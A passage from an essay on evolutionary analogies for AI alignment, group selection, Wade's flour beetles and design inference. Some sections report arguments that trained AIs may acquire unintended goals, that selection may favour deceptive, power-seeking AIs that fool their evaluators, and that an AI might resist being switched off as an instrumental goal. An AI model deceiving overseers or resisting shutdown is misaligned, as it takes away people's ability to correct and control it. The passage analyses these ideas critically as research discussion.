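Another reason is that animals were learning from rewards long before any could reason about distant consequences. These animals could not work out that eating fat in autumn would help them survive the winter and breed in spring, but they could taste that the fat was good. So selection favoured immediate rewards for behaviour that tended to lead to offspring later, such as eating, having sex, making allies and exploring. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. Replacing these rewards with a single desire for fitness would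 have required many changes at once, which selection can seldom make.

Yudkowsky concludes that "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." This makes the criterion sound more unified than it is, since selection does not steadily increase any one quantity, even average fitness. But his explanation does not depend on a single criterion, because each desire could spread by leading to more copies of the genes behind it in the situations where it operated, whether or not it was consistent with the others.

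### From the desires to the criterion

Suppose an outsider who knew nothing about human origins had a complete list of what people want. Sexual desire and love of children would suggest that selection for reproduction played some part in shaping people. But the list would also include contraception, diet soda and recordings of Bach, and the outsider might reasonably guess that something had selected people for pleasure or status.

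Humans have an advantage over this outsider because they know their desires from the inside, but they did not discover inclusive fitness by examining those desires. Hamilton defined it only in 1964, by thinking about genetics and about animals that help their relatives.

The outsider would need to know what the ancestral environment was like. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about features of past environments that lasted long enough for selection to respond to them. An outsider who saw only a modern city might conclude that the taste for sugar exists to cause tooth decay. To make sense of it, they would need to know that human ancestors ate fruit and faced famine. They would also need to know how inheritance works, or they might think that selection favoured helping a nephew for the good of the group.

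Watching which people have the most children today would not be enough for an outsider to work out what selection favoured. Tooby and Cosmides point out that once everyone carries an allele, it no longer causes inherited differences between individuals. Most of what selection has built is universal in this way, so a study of present differences in fitness misses it. Some desires may also be side effects of others, as the thumping of the heart is a side effect of pumping blood, and an outsider could not infer directly from these what selection favoured.

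With all this information, an outsider could probably infer something close to inclusive fitness, because so many separate traits would fit it. But they would already know most of the theory of evolution, and the list of desires would mainly confirm that theory.

### From the criterion to the desires

Someone who knew only that evolution selects for reproductive success could predict that evolved creatures will find energy, avoid being eaten for long enough to breed, and reproduce somehow. They probably could not predict friendship. Male lions, which evolved under the same criterion as people, often kill cubs fathered by other males.

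In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess at how sympathy arose. Early humans gained from predicting who would help them and who would betray them. Because other people's brains worked much like their own, they could make these predictions by imagining themselves in another person's place. But the imagined feelings were not fully separate from real ones, which is why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with imaginary aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. These aliens might calculate that one individual shares half their ancestry and another an eighth, and help each accordingly, without feeling any general warmth.

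The story about sympathy is admittedly speculative, but it helps show what a forecaster would need to know. Facts about the ancestral environment, such as how much people depended on allies, would support predicting that people would cooperate in some way. Whether they would do so out of affection or by keeping track of favours would depend on what their brains could already do and which mutations happened to occur. Earlier mutations similarly affected whether one of Lenski's populations evolved the ability to use citrate.

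Music is even harder to explain. Darwin thought it began as courtship. The psychologist Steven Pinker has compared it to cheesecake, which pleases people by combining things they evolved to like for other reasons. Both men knew what evolution selects for and that people enjoy music, but they disagreed about how one led to the other. Someone who knew only what evolution selects for would have had no reason to predict music.

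### The argument about AI training

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers are in much the same position as this forecaster. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They start with a neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and train it by gradient descent. This method calculates how a slight change to each parameter would affect the network's score on some examples, adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats these steps many times.

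Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, like natural selection, acts on outward results, and that many different inner drives could produce the same results during training. They expect those drives to diverge from what the developers intended once the AI has options it lacked in training, just as a liking for sweetness stopped matching the need for energy. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote them as saying that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly unlike ours. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI much more powerful than humans would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

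Soares defends the premise about humans separately, in *humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He asks readers to imagine an offer in which they die now and their atoms are made into something that spreads their genes as effectively as those atoms can. Anyone who cared most about inclusive fitness should be delighted by this offer, but hardly anyone would be. A reader can accept this argument about humans and still doubt that it shows anything about AI.

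The AI researcher Quintin Pope doubts that the gap between evolved creatures' goals and what selected them shows that trained AIs will have a similar gap. He explains in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that selection changes genes, genes set up a brain that learns, and a person's values form as that brain learns. Whatever an animal has learned is lost when it dies, so selection can act on learning only through the genes, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself. Pope also objects to treating modern life as a test of brains that evolution "trained" long ago, because everyone who loves ice cream today grew up in a world that contained it, ate some and found it rewarding. The only lesson he draws from this for developers is that they should not reward an AI for behaving badly. He adds that selection could not have given early humans a desire for inclusive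 fitness, because they had no concept of it, but an AI trained on human writing will have a concept of human values.

Barnett and colleagues likewise compare gradient descent to learning within a lifetime. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in this case training produces the intended result.

In another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference between the two processes but think it makes things worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify how to behave in every situation. A few genes that make people care about honesty may be easier for selection to find than a complete guide to when lying is safe. Gradient descent can instil vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it could produce an AI that talks like a friend without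 being one.

Pope seems right that developers have much finer control than selection had. He also makes the good point that people learned about inclusive fitness after selection had already shaped their desires, while an AI may have a concept of what its developers want while they are still training it. But controlling an AI's parameters is not the same as controlling its motives. If two motives lead to the same score on every training example, training on those scores cannot select the better one, just as ancestral meals could not select a desire for energy over a desire for sweetness. Yudkowsky and Soares show that gradient descent could settle on a shallow imitation of friendliness, but not that it will. The human case shows that goals can differ from the criterion that selected them, but it is a poor guide to how often they will differ under another process.

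### How far humans have strayed

Other critics dispute the premise that humans are misaligned with evolution. In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that evolution succeeded by its own measure, because human intelligence has enormously increased the number of copies of human genes. He adds that if intelligent species usually strayed from fitness and died out, we should expect to find traces of them, such as the ruins of cities built by elephants. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue about Cannell's argument, contrasts it with the view that people don't try to maximise their inclusive fitness.

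*the evolution argument sucks*, a 2026 post, argues that a stronger reproductive drive in early humans might have led to fewer people today, because raising children who survive takes much besides wanting to reproduce, so the drive people have is not necessarily a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A lot of people want kids* that the desires that once led to reproduction now lead to it less often. In the most industrialised regions, births per woman fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. Sperm banks pay their donors, although a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would pay to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other machinery, prevents every disease and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, because parents love their children and don't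 care much about DNA.

Cannell is talking about results so far, while Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about what people want and what they would do with more options, so both could be right. But selection favours variants that spread faster than their rivals, even at the population's expense, as in the prisoner's dilemma. It does not favour a larger number of human genes or people as such. An allele for a stronger reproductive drive might have spread among early humans even if the result had been fewer people in 2026. For the same reason, falling birth rates do not mean that selection has stopped. If some people have more children partly because of their genes, those genes will become more common. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that a billion more years of this might produce real fitness maximisers.

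Cannell's argument from the absence of ruins is weak. As far as anyone knows, only one species on Earth has developed technology, and it has had reliable contraception for only a few generations.

### Expecting AI to want power

People can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that AI will have the drives evolution gave to animals. Humans and other apes compete for rank, so people readily imagine that a very intelligent machine would want to dominate them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has answered that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

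AI systems might be undergoing a kind of natural selection now. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that they already meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and companies keep the successful ones. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that are deceptive and seek power.

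The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, agrees that AI systems meet the conditions but doubts that selfishness will follow. Dogs also meet them, yet most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which ones reproduce and reject those that bite. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, and most customers want them to be safe. Aviation has become much safer even though it is also fiercely competitive. Boudry admits that domestication has limits, since sheep and pigs still struggle when someone tries to kill them. He also thinks it would be very dangerous to let superintelligent AIs compete and reproduce without human control.

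His argument concerns only drives that selection might produce. His essay is based on a paper of the same name, *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Simon Friederich. The paper sets aside Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that an AI with almost any goal might try to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal otherwise. Self-preservation would then be an instrumental goal, sought for the sake of something else, and an AI could have it without any evolutionary history. So LeCun's reply does not remove the worry either.

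The comparison with dogs also depends on what breeders can see. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and this limit makes the comparison less comforting if an AI can influence how it appears. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how many resources each one gets. If deceiving the human evaluators brings an AI more resources than its real ability alone would, selection in this model favours deception as well as ability, even though humans control the rewards throughout.

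According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), whether selection would favour AIs that give up some of their own replication to serve humans depends on where the humans direct their help. If every AI benefits equally from a thriving human population, those that serve humans give up replication that the others keep, and they are outcompeted, like cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. Service can spread if humans mainly reward the AIs that serve them, or mainly restore those AIs after a disaster. It can spread even when it reduces replication in normal times, because long-run growth depends on bad periods as well as good ones, as with the plants in wet and dry years. But selection stops favouring service altogether if humans are too poor at telling which AIs are serving them, or if the AIs can recover well enough without human help.

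## Predators that were expected to limit their own breeding

Foxes that eat every rabbit in a valley will starve. A prudent fox would have fewer cubs and leave enough rabbits to breed, and until the mid-1960s some biologists believed that animals did roughly this. The best known, the British zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards, argued in 1962 that many animals keep their numbers below the level at which they would run short of food. He thought that birds gather in flocks partly to gauge how crowded an area is, and that some then put off breeding. Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) names Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton among the others who thought predators restrained themselves.

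The usual explanation was group selection, in which whole groups survive and spread at different rates. If a species lives in many separate populations, those that breed too fast will use up their food and die out, while those that limit their breeding will survive and send colonists into the empty territory. Restraint should therefore become more common.

The biologist George Williams published the most influential reply in 1966. A fox that has fewer cubs saves some rabbits, but its unrestrained neighbours catch them and feed them to larger litters. Restrained foxes therefore become rarer in each generation within any one valley. For restraint to spread, group selection has to make up this loss faster than it occurs.

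Small families can also have a simpler explanation, which is that laying fewer eggs can leave a parent with more surviving young. Suppose a bird can lay eight small eggs, of which 30 per cent produce surviving young, or four large ones, of which 70 per cent do. The larger clutch gives 2.4 survivors on average and the smaller one 2.8, so an allele for laying four eggs will spread whether or not food is running out. Evidence of sacrifice would therefore have to show that parents could have raised more surviving young, not just that they could have laid more eggs. According to Yudkowsky, Williams showed that the known cases of apparent restraint closely matched what was best for the individual.

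### When restraint can spread

Group selection for restraint is possible in principle. Let $C$ be the number of offspring an animal gives up and $B$ the number its neighbours gain as a result. Let $F_{ST}$ be the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours who benefit. Restraint spreads if

$$\frac{C}{B} < F_{ST}$$

This is Hamilton's rule rearranged, with neighbours in place of siblings, and it is hard to satisfy. Suppose a fox has one cub fewer than it could. The rabbits that cub would have eaten can feed about one cub elsewhere, so the neighbours gain hardly more than the fox loses unless the spared rabbits go on to breed. If the rabbits do breed, and the neighbours raise four extra cubs between them, $C/B$ is 1/4, and restraint spreads only if neighbouring foxes are more closely related than half-siblings. If their relatedness is 0.05, the four extra cubs are equivalent to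 only 0.2 of the fox's own. The neighbours would have to gain more than twenty cubs for every one given up.

Yudkowsky describes a simulation in which selfless animals lose 3 per cent of their fitness, but a group made up entirely of them does twice as well as a group of selfish ones. Both kinds persist when each group has 25 animals and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of those that die. Selfishness takes over completely if the groups have 50 members or the loss rises to 6 per cent, and completely or almost completely if the benefit is halved. When the loss is above 10 per cent, group selection works only in groups of about five.

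Migration is a major reason group selection is weak, because it reduces the differences between groups that selection acts on. Selection between groups is also slow, because groups often last for many generations while individuals are replaced in each one, according to lecture slides from the University of Utah. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* includes a further condition for group selection to work, that failed groups should leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. Most biologists think these conditions rarely occur together.

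People who know the dispute well disagree about what ended it. Yudkowsky says observation counted for more than mathematics, since predators did not restrain themselves and their populations often crashed, though he admits he has forgotten which species the argument was about. Marín, Clark and colleagues argue in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* that biologists rejected group selection because it seemed theoretically implausible, not because of evidence. Both have a side in the argument. But the mathematics shows only that restraint needs unusual conditions, so biologists still had to find out how often those conditions hold and what selection does when they do.

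### Wade's beetles

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created the conditions himself, using the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*, which is about 4 millimetres long and lives in its own food. *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* (Pointer, Gage and Spurgin, 2021) gives its development time from egg to adult as about 30 days. Wade kept many small groups and counted the adults in each every 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next set of groups with beetles from the groups that had the most adults, and in another with beetles from those that had the fewest. In a control treatment every group founded one new group, so no group left more successors than any other.

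The treatments diverged within three or four generations and sometimes differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the groups selected for high numbers averaged 178 adults and those selected for low numbers averaged 20.

The control groups had meanwhile fallen from more than 200 adults to about 50. Wade attributed this to selection among the individuals within each group, which can leave a population worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Goldsby and colleagues point to cannibalism as a likely example. A beetle benefits from eating its neighbours' eggs, but a group of such beetles stays small. The groups selected for high numbers did not grow beyond their starting size, so group selection mainly prevented this decline.

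Wade published the results in 1976. He had also run tests to find out how the beetles had changed, measuring how many eggs females laid, how long the young took to develop, how much the beetles weighed, and how often adults and larvae ate eggs and other young. Changes in all of these explained part of the difference in numbers.

### Did the beetles eat their daughters?

In Yudkowsky's more memorable version, the adult insects selected for low numbers evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to restrain their breeding. He repeats this in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) and cites Wade's 1976 paper for it.

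The philosopher Joe Carlsmith could not find this result in the paper while writing *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024). In Wade's table, adults from the low-number treatment ate *fewer* eggs and larvae than the controls, and about as many as adults from the high-number treatment. Carlsmith found nothing about female larvae and wondered whether Yudkowsky had meant a different paper.

The table averages all the populations in each treatment, which Wade explains is misleading. He was surprised that the low-number populations had far fewer adults than the controls, even though on average they did as well or better on every trait he measured. When he looked at the populations individually, he found that they differed significantly from one another on five of the nine traits and had become small in different ways. Some ate more of their young than the controls did, while others developed more slowly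 or laid fewer eggs.

Cannibalism increased in some of the populations that Wade selected for low numbers, but not on average, and it was one of several changes that kept populations small. The paper doesn't support the claim that the beetles ate mainly females. One of the nine traits was the sex ratio among pupae that survived cannibalism by adults. If some populations had eaten mainly females, their ratios should have stood out, but apparently they didn't. Pointer and colleagues report that female flour beetles eat more than males, so someone may have misread this as females being eaten more, though this is only a guess.

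The beetles were also cannibalistic before Wade's experiment, and his selection changed how much cannibalism there was. Pointer and colleagues describe cannibalism as central to how *Tribolium* populations regulate their size, and different populations keep different rates of it for many tens of generations.

Biologists have also simplified the story. Goldsby and colleagues write that cannibalism was more common when small groups were favoured. Binghamton University's *Beyond 'survival' of the fittest*, a news article about a review that Wade co-wrote, reports that egg cannibalism evolved in the small groups. Both statements are true of some populations but not of the average.

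The correction matters because some of the populations did lay fewer eggs, which Yudkowsky says they did not do. This is close to the solution that a person would think of first, although it was not restraint in Wynne-Edwards's sense, since the beetles were not saving food. The experiment also did not directly test Wynne-Edwards's theory. He expected selection to favour groups that did not exhaust their food, whereas Wade selected groups with few adults, even if cannibalism had kept their numbers low and they had plenty of food.

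### Solutions that do not come to mind

Yudkowsky uses the episode to explain a general mistake. Suppose a tribe knows that food will soon be short. Someone might suggest that each couple have only one child. It wouldn't occur to anyone to suggest that couples have as many children as possible and then eat one another's children. There are far too many possible plans to examine, so a brain has to search mainly among those its owner would rank highly.

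Considering only plans that seem good works well for choosing what to do, but badly for predicting another optimisation process, which may rank plans differently. In natural selection, an allele for eating other animals' young can displace an allele for restrained breeding. A biologist who asks how the predators could avoid running out of food may never think of the first allele, and so never compare the two.

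Hardly anyone openly argues that evolution will do something because they would do it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks people reach conclusions about evolution this way and then find more respectable arguments for them. In his view, the group selectionists started with an attractive picture of nature in balance and later used group selection to justify it. He suggests that humans are good at such rationalisation because their ancestors gained by persuading others that the tribe's interests required what they themselves wanted.

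The point about orderings is right, whatever biologists were thinking in 1962. The historical diagnosis is less secure, because Yudkowsky quotes nothing from Wynne-Edwards, Allee or Brereton to show that they found restraint appealing first and looked for reasons later. They had another reason to believe in restraint, because many animals do breed more slowly than they could. They also lacked a clear statement of the conditions under which it would spread, since Hamilton's rule appeared only in 1964. Without that rule, the argument that greedy populations die out sounds reasonable even to someone who doesn't find restraint appealing.

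Wade's beetles support part of the diagnosis. Selection for small populations produced several kinds of change, and anyone who expected only lower fertility would have missed most of them. But lower fertility, a person's first idea, was one of the changes.

This is also a single episode, and Yudkowsky chose it because the biologists were wrong. Braitenberg, by contrast, found a plausible explanation of symmetry detectors by thinking like a designer. To know whether imagining human aims usually misleads biologists, one would also have to count the cases in which it helped.

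The story about female larvae suggests that people on guard against a comforting picture of nature can accept a horrifying one too easily. It makes selection look crueller than the data do, and it suits an essay about how alien selection is.

### Group selection after the dispute

Yudkowsky acknowledges that group selection later returned in a different form. Biologists now often speak of multilevel selection, in which selection acts on individuals and their groups at the same time. *Ecology and multilevel selection explain aggression in spider colonies* reports that most evolutionary biologists accept that selection between groups can favour cooperation. They disagree about how often selection within groups cancels this effect.

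In the most famous demonstration after Wade's, William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried two ways of increasing egg production in hens. The biologist David Sloan Wilson describes the results in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. When Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because the best layers were often birds that attacked their cage-mates. Production rose by 160 per cent in about six generations when he bred from all the hens in the best cages. Indiana University's *IU biologist’s landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) reports that deaths from pecking fell from 68 per cent to under 9 per cent.

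The hens in each cage were siblings, so some critics call this kin selection. Wilson correctly replies that they were siblings under both methods, so kinship cannot explain the difference in results. But he also says that housing sisters together put aggressive hens in some cages and peaceful ones in others, which gave Muir more to choose between. The condition for restraint also requires high relatedness within groups, so the two descriptions seem to give the same reason for the second method's success.

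In Wilson's own experiment, he and William Swenson sterilised soil in flowerpots, added six grams of well-mixed unsterilised soil to each, and grew a small plant called *Arabidopsis*. They then used soil from under the largest plants to start one line of new pots, and soil from under the smallest to start another. Each pot had started with millions of microbes and the pots had hardly differed at first, but small differences grew as the microbes interacted, and the two lines diverged. Wilson thinks such interactions explain why group selection has worked better in laboratories than early models predicted, since those models were based on simple genes for selfishness and altruism.

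In all these experiments a person chose which groups would reproduce. *Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour*, by Boots, Childs and colleagues, reports an experiment in which nobody did. The researchers studied Indian meal moths, whose larvae eat one another, and changed only how far the insects could disperse. Where dispersal was more limited, larvae mostly met their relatives, and the moths evolved to be less cannibalistic. This is a good test of the condition for restraint because it raised relatedness among neighbours and left the rest to selection.

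Goldsby and colleagues produced reproductive restraint in a computer experiment. They kept self-copying programs in 400 groups. A program copied itself faster if it performed one of five tasks, and some tasks increased its speed more than others. At regular intervals, sets of five groups competed, and the group that performed the most kinds of task was copied. In groups with several lineages, those whose tasks gave the largest speed increases evolved to hold back their own reproduction, which let the others survive. With no migration, groups performed 4.5 of the five tasks on average. This fell to 3.0 when 5 per cent of offspring moved to another group, and to 2.1 at 20 per cent. So selection can favour restraint among neighbours under the right conditions, but migration quickly weakens group selection, as Williams's side had argued.

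It is harder to say how often wild animals meet such conditions. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* (Eldakar and Gallup, 2011) describes laboratory pools of water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds. Pools with less aggressive males produced three times as many adults as pools with highly aggressive males, even though aggressive males do better than their immediate rivals. But the outcome in nature also depends on how the striders move between pools.

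Marín and colleagues found 280 studies that they count as empirical support for multilevel selection, 100 of them in the field. They counted a study as support if the researchers explicitly measured selection at more than one level, whether or not selection between groups was stronger. They list ten studies of natural populations in which selection on individuals was stronger, and they warn that studies finding no group effect may never have been published. The review does establish that group selection occurs, but it gives no particular support to the idea that predators ration their prey.

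Enforcement can also make restraint worthwhile for the individual. Worker honeybees eat one another's eggs, so a worker gains little by laying any, and most refrain from breeding. The bees thus combine the restraint that Wynne-Edwards proposed with eating others' offspring, the solution that Yudkowsky thought would never occur to a human being.

### Seeing purpose in nature

Psychologists have better evidence for a related tendency to accept purposes where there are none. In experiments Deborah Kelemen published in 1999, young schoolchildren and adults chose between explanations of why some prehistoric rocks were pointed. The children tended to prefer the idea that the rocks were pointed so that animals could scratch themselves, while the adults tended to prefer the idea that bits of material had piled up over a long time.

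Adults make similar mistakes when they are rushed. In 2009 Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked students to judge statements such as the claim that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesise. Students who had only about three seconds per statement accepted more of the false ones. In 2013 Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston repeated the test with 80 physical scientists from leading American universities. The scientists accepted fewer false statements about purpose than students did, but they too accepted more of them when rushed, while still doing well on control statements. They did no better than humanities scholars, so the improvement over students seems to come from long education in general rather than scientific training.

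Kelemen interprets the results to mean that people explain nature by purposes from childhood, and that education suppresses this habit without removing it. Some of the errors might also come from hurried readers taking "so that" to mean "with the result that". This would explain the children's answers less easily, since they had two different explanations to choose from.

These results make it less surprising that people speak of what evolution wants, but they do not explain Wynne-Edwards's mistake very well, since he had years to think and wrote a book of more than 600 pages. They also do not test Yudkowsky's claim directly. A child who thinks rocks are pointed for the benefit of itchy animals sees a purpose where there is none, whereas Yudkowsky's biologists were considering a process that does favour some outcomes over others, and they expected it to favour the ones they liked. A closer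 test would be to describe Wade's method to people who had never heard of it, ask them to list the ways the beetles might change, and count how many thought of slow development or eating the young.

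## Recognising a designed object without knowing its purpose

Kelemen's schoolchildren saw a purpose in pointed rocks. William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) opens with a stone that he thought needed no such explanation. Someone who kicks a stone while crossing a heath can suppose that it has always been there. They can't suppose this about a watch, because its parts work together to move the hands at a steady rate. The wheels are brass, which doesn't rust, and the spring is elastic steel. The only glass is over the face, where the owner has to see through it. Paley concluded that the watch had a maker who understood how it worked and intended its use, and he argued the same about eyes.

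Paley thought this conclusion would hold even if the finder had never seen anyone make a watch, the watch kept bad time, or some of its parts had no known use. He also didn't think it would matter if the maker were "an agent of a different species". But he assumed throughout that the finder knows what the watch is for. He wrote that ignorance of other matters is harmless because the finder "knows the utility of the end". A visitor to another planet might not know what an object there is for.

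### What the work reveals about the designer

Hume had already attacked arguments like Paley's in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779. One character, Cleanthes, infers from the order in nature that something like a human mind produced it. Another, Philo, asks what Cleanthes could then know about this mind. Cleanthes could not know that the mind was perfect. A peasant who has heard only one poem, the *Aeneid*, cannot say whether it has faults or how it ranks among poems, and we have seen only one world. Cleanthes also could not know that there was a single designer, since many people join in building a ship or a city. For all he knows, the world is the first attempt of some "infant deity" who was ashamed of it and gave it up.

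The designer might not be clever. Someone who admires a ship may imagine a brilliant carpenter, then meet "a stupid mechanic" who copied other ships. Generations of trial and error produced the design. Philo suggests that worlds might also have improved this way, after many botched attempts.

Cleanthes replies that all of Philo's alternatives still involve design. He is right, but Philo has already allowed that one might conjecture that the universe arose from "something like design". Philo argues that this conjecture gives almost no information about the designer. The carpenter example also casts doubt on the conjecture itself, because if trial and error can produce a fine ship through people who barely understand it, perhaps it can produce one without anyone involved.

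Paley imagined a watch that contains tools for making another watch like itself. He said this would explain where the second watch came from but not why its parts suit their use. That seems right if every copy is exact. But inexact copies could meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and their parts could then come to suit a use without anyone planning it.

### A designer with unknown aims

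Sober has a sharper version of Hume's objection. He argues that we compare two explanations of an object by how probable each makes what we observe. We cannot work out that probability for "a designer made it" until we add assumptions about what the designer wanted and was able to do.

Suppose an explorer on an apparently empty planet finds a bank of stones across a valley, with a gap where the river runs through. A landslide or builders could have made it. Rivers often cut through landslides, so say a landslide leaves such a gap 30 per cent of the time. Builders who wanted to store water might leave one only 2 per cent of the time. Builders who wanted a road across the valley, without flooding the land upstream, might leave one 70 per cent of the time.

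If the explorer assumes that builders would have wanted to store water, the gap is fifteen times as probable after a landslide. If they would have wanted a road, it is more than twice as probable with builders. The stones are the same in both cases, and only the assumed goal has changed. An explorer who is unsure of the goal has to average over the possibilities:

$$P(E \mid D) = \sum_g P(g \mid D)\,P(E \mid g, D)$$

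Here $E$ is what the explorer sees, $D$ is the claim that someone designed it, and each $g$ is a goal the designer might have had. If the only possible goals are storing water and building a road, the gap is evidence of builders only if the explorer thinks storing water is less than 59 per cent likely.

Sober requires assumptions about a designer's goals and abilities to have some support apart from the object itself. Otherwise, anyone could save the design hypothesis by supposing that the builders wanted a bank with exactly this gap in exactly this place. That would make the probability of the gap 1, but the same kind of supposition would work for any heap of stones anywhere. For a watch on an English heath we have plenty of independent support, because we know what people want and what they can make. Sober applies the requirement to opponents of design as well. Stephen Jay Gould argued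 that no sensible designer would have given the panda its clumsy thumb, which assumes some knowledge of what a designer of pandas would want. Critics who cite the backward retina as evidence against design face the same difficulty.

*Paley's Argument For Design* also argues that we recognise design mainly through background knowledge, and that function probably has little to do with it. Suppose Paley had found a modern computer processor. He would see at once that someone had made it, though he would not recognise the materials and could not guess what it did. If he found a rabbit's heart, he might know exactly what it was for and how well its materials suited the job, but this would not oblige him to infer a designer. According to the paper, we recognise a watch as an artefact because we know that brass and cogwheels do not occur in nature.

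### The machine on another planet

Yudkowsky imagined landing on another planet, knowing little about what occurs naturally there, and finding a gleaming metal machine. It has dozens of meshing gears and flexible cables made of superconductor, a material that carries electric current without resistance. He would have no idea what the machine did, but he would feel sure that something intelligent had built it.

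This puzzled him because he thinks of intelligence as an ability to hit narrow targets among many possibilities, and recognising a hit should require knowing the target. If the aliens might have wanted anything, a clump of dirt or a rain cloud could be what they wanted, and there would be no reason to single out the machine.

His answer begins with the parts. Metal is hard and keeps its shape for a long time, which is useful to anyone whose aim stays the same from day to day, because they can probably keep using the same means. Gears carry mechanical force from one place to another, which is useful if it is more efficient to generate force in one place and distribute it, whatever the force is used for. Gears that mesh are unlikely to be an accident, because most pairs of random shapes would jam or fly apart if something turned them against each other. The explorer therefore recognises solutions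 to smaller problems, which builders with many different aims would have to solve.

The argument still assumes that the aliens' aims have some regularity. If explorers see aliens making cheesecakes in many places and at many times, they conclude that the aliens like cheesecake, rather than treating each cake as a coincidence, because they expected in advance that an alien's aims would show some pattern. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an agent whose goals change at random from moment to moment, like the snow on an untuned television. Such an agent would have no particular use for durable materials, and its behaviour would look like noise.

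Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the general principle that very different final goals, which agents pursue for their own sake, tend to lead to similar instrumental goals. An agent that wants diamonds and one that wants paperclips may share no final goals, but both need energy, and the best way to transport it probably doesn't depend much on which they are making. Arbital adds that convergence should increase with ability. Two strong chess programs are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks may lead them to different moves.

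This is a partial answer to Sober. The explorer in the valley got opposite verdicts because the gap was much more probable under one goal than under the other. Suppose instead that aliens would use superconducting cables between 20 and 30 per cent of the time, whatever they were making, and that natural processes on the planet would produce such cables once in a million cases. The cables are then at least 200,000 times as probable under design as under natural processes, so assuming a different one of those goals would not reverse the verdict.

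The explorer learns little about the aliens' final goal from finding the cables. Suppose the aliens were equally likely to be making cars or computers, with a 20 per cent chance of using such cables for cars and a 30 per cent chance for computers. Finding the cables then raises the probability of computers only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the cables were equally likely to be used for both, finding them would not change the probabilities. Evidence that builders would leave in pursuit of nearly any goal is good evidence that there was a builder, but it does little to identify the builder's final goal because so many goals would produce it.

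The assumption of regular goals is much weaker than the assumption that builders want to store water, so it needs less support. But it could still be wrong, and an explorer who relied on it would miss an optimiser with very irregular aims. The explorer also has to assume that the aliens are competent, since poor engineers might have wanted a superconductor and never found one.

### When a common means is not the best one

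It is easy to overstate how far agents with different goals will converge on the same methods. According to Arbital, agents may not choose a method that would help with most goals, because a better one may exist. A $20,000 ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but they would do better to buy one from somebody else for $400. Broad predictions, such as "these aliens will obtain materials somehow", are therefore safer than narrow ones, such as "they will mine them with pickaxes". Even good general rules have exceptions, since a goal can itself rule out a useful method, as the goal of making paperclips without using superconductors does.

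A common instrumental goal can also become a final one. An agent that wanted only paperclips would seek information when it expected that to lead to more paperclips. Humans are often curious about things they will never use, and Arbital counts this curiosity among the separate desires that natural selection gave them instead of a single desire for fitness. An alien watching people build a telescope could reasonably guess that they wanted information, but it could not tell from the telescope whether they had a further use for it or just wanted to know.

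Even the reasoning about metal depends on what the builder was trying to do. People build bombs to fly apart, and they put fuses in electric circuits to melt when the current is too high. A visitor who judged by durability would think a fuse was badly made. A bomb has to hold together until someone sets it off, so solid casing and careful wiring may still be evidence that somebody made it. But whether it is *well* made depends on its function, and a visitor who doesn't know the function can't judge that, just as Hume's peasant can't judge the *Aeneid*.

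### Gears that nobody designed

The young of *Issus coleoptratus*, a planthopper common in European gardens, have gears on their hind legs. *Interacting Gears Synchronize Propulsive Leg Movements in a Jumping Insect* (Burrows and Sutton, 2013) describes a curved strip of 10 to 12 teeth at the top of each hind leg. Each strip is less than half a millimetre long, and its teeth mesh with those on the other leg.

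The insect's hind legs swing outwards in nearly the same plane beneath its body, so if one pushed off before the other, the insect would spin. It takes off in about two thousandths of a second, at up to 3.9 metres per second. The legs begin to move within 30 millionths of a second of each other. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so nerves alone could not synchronise the legs this closely.

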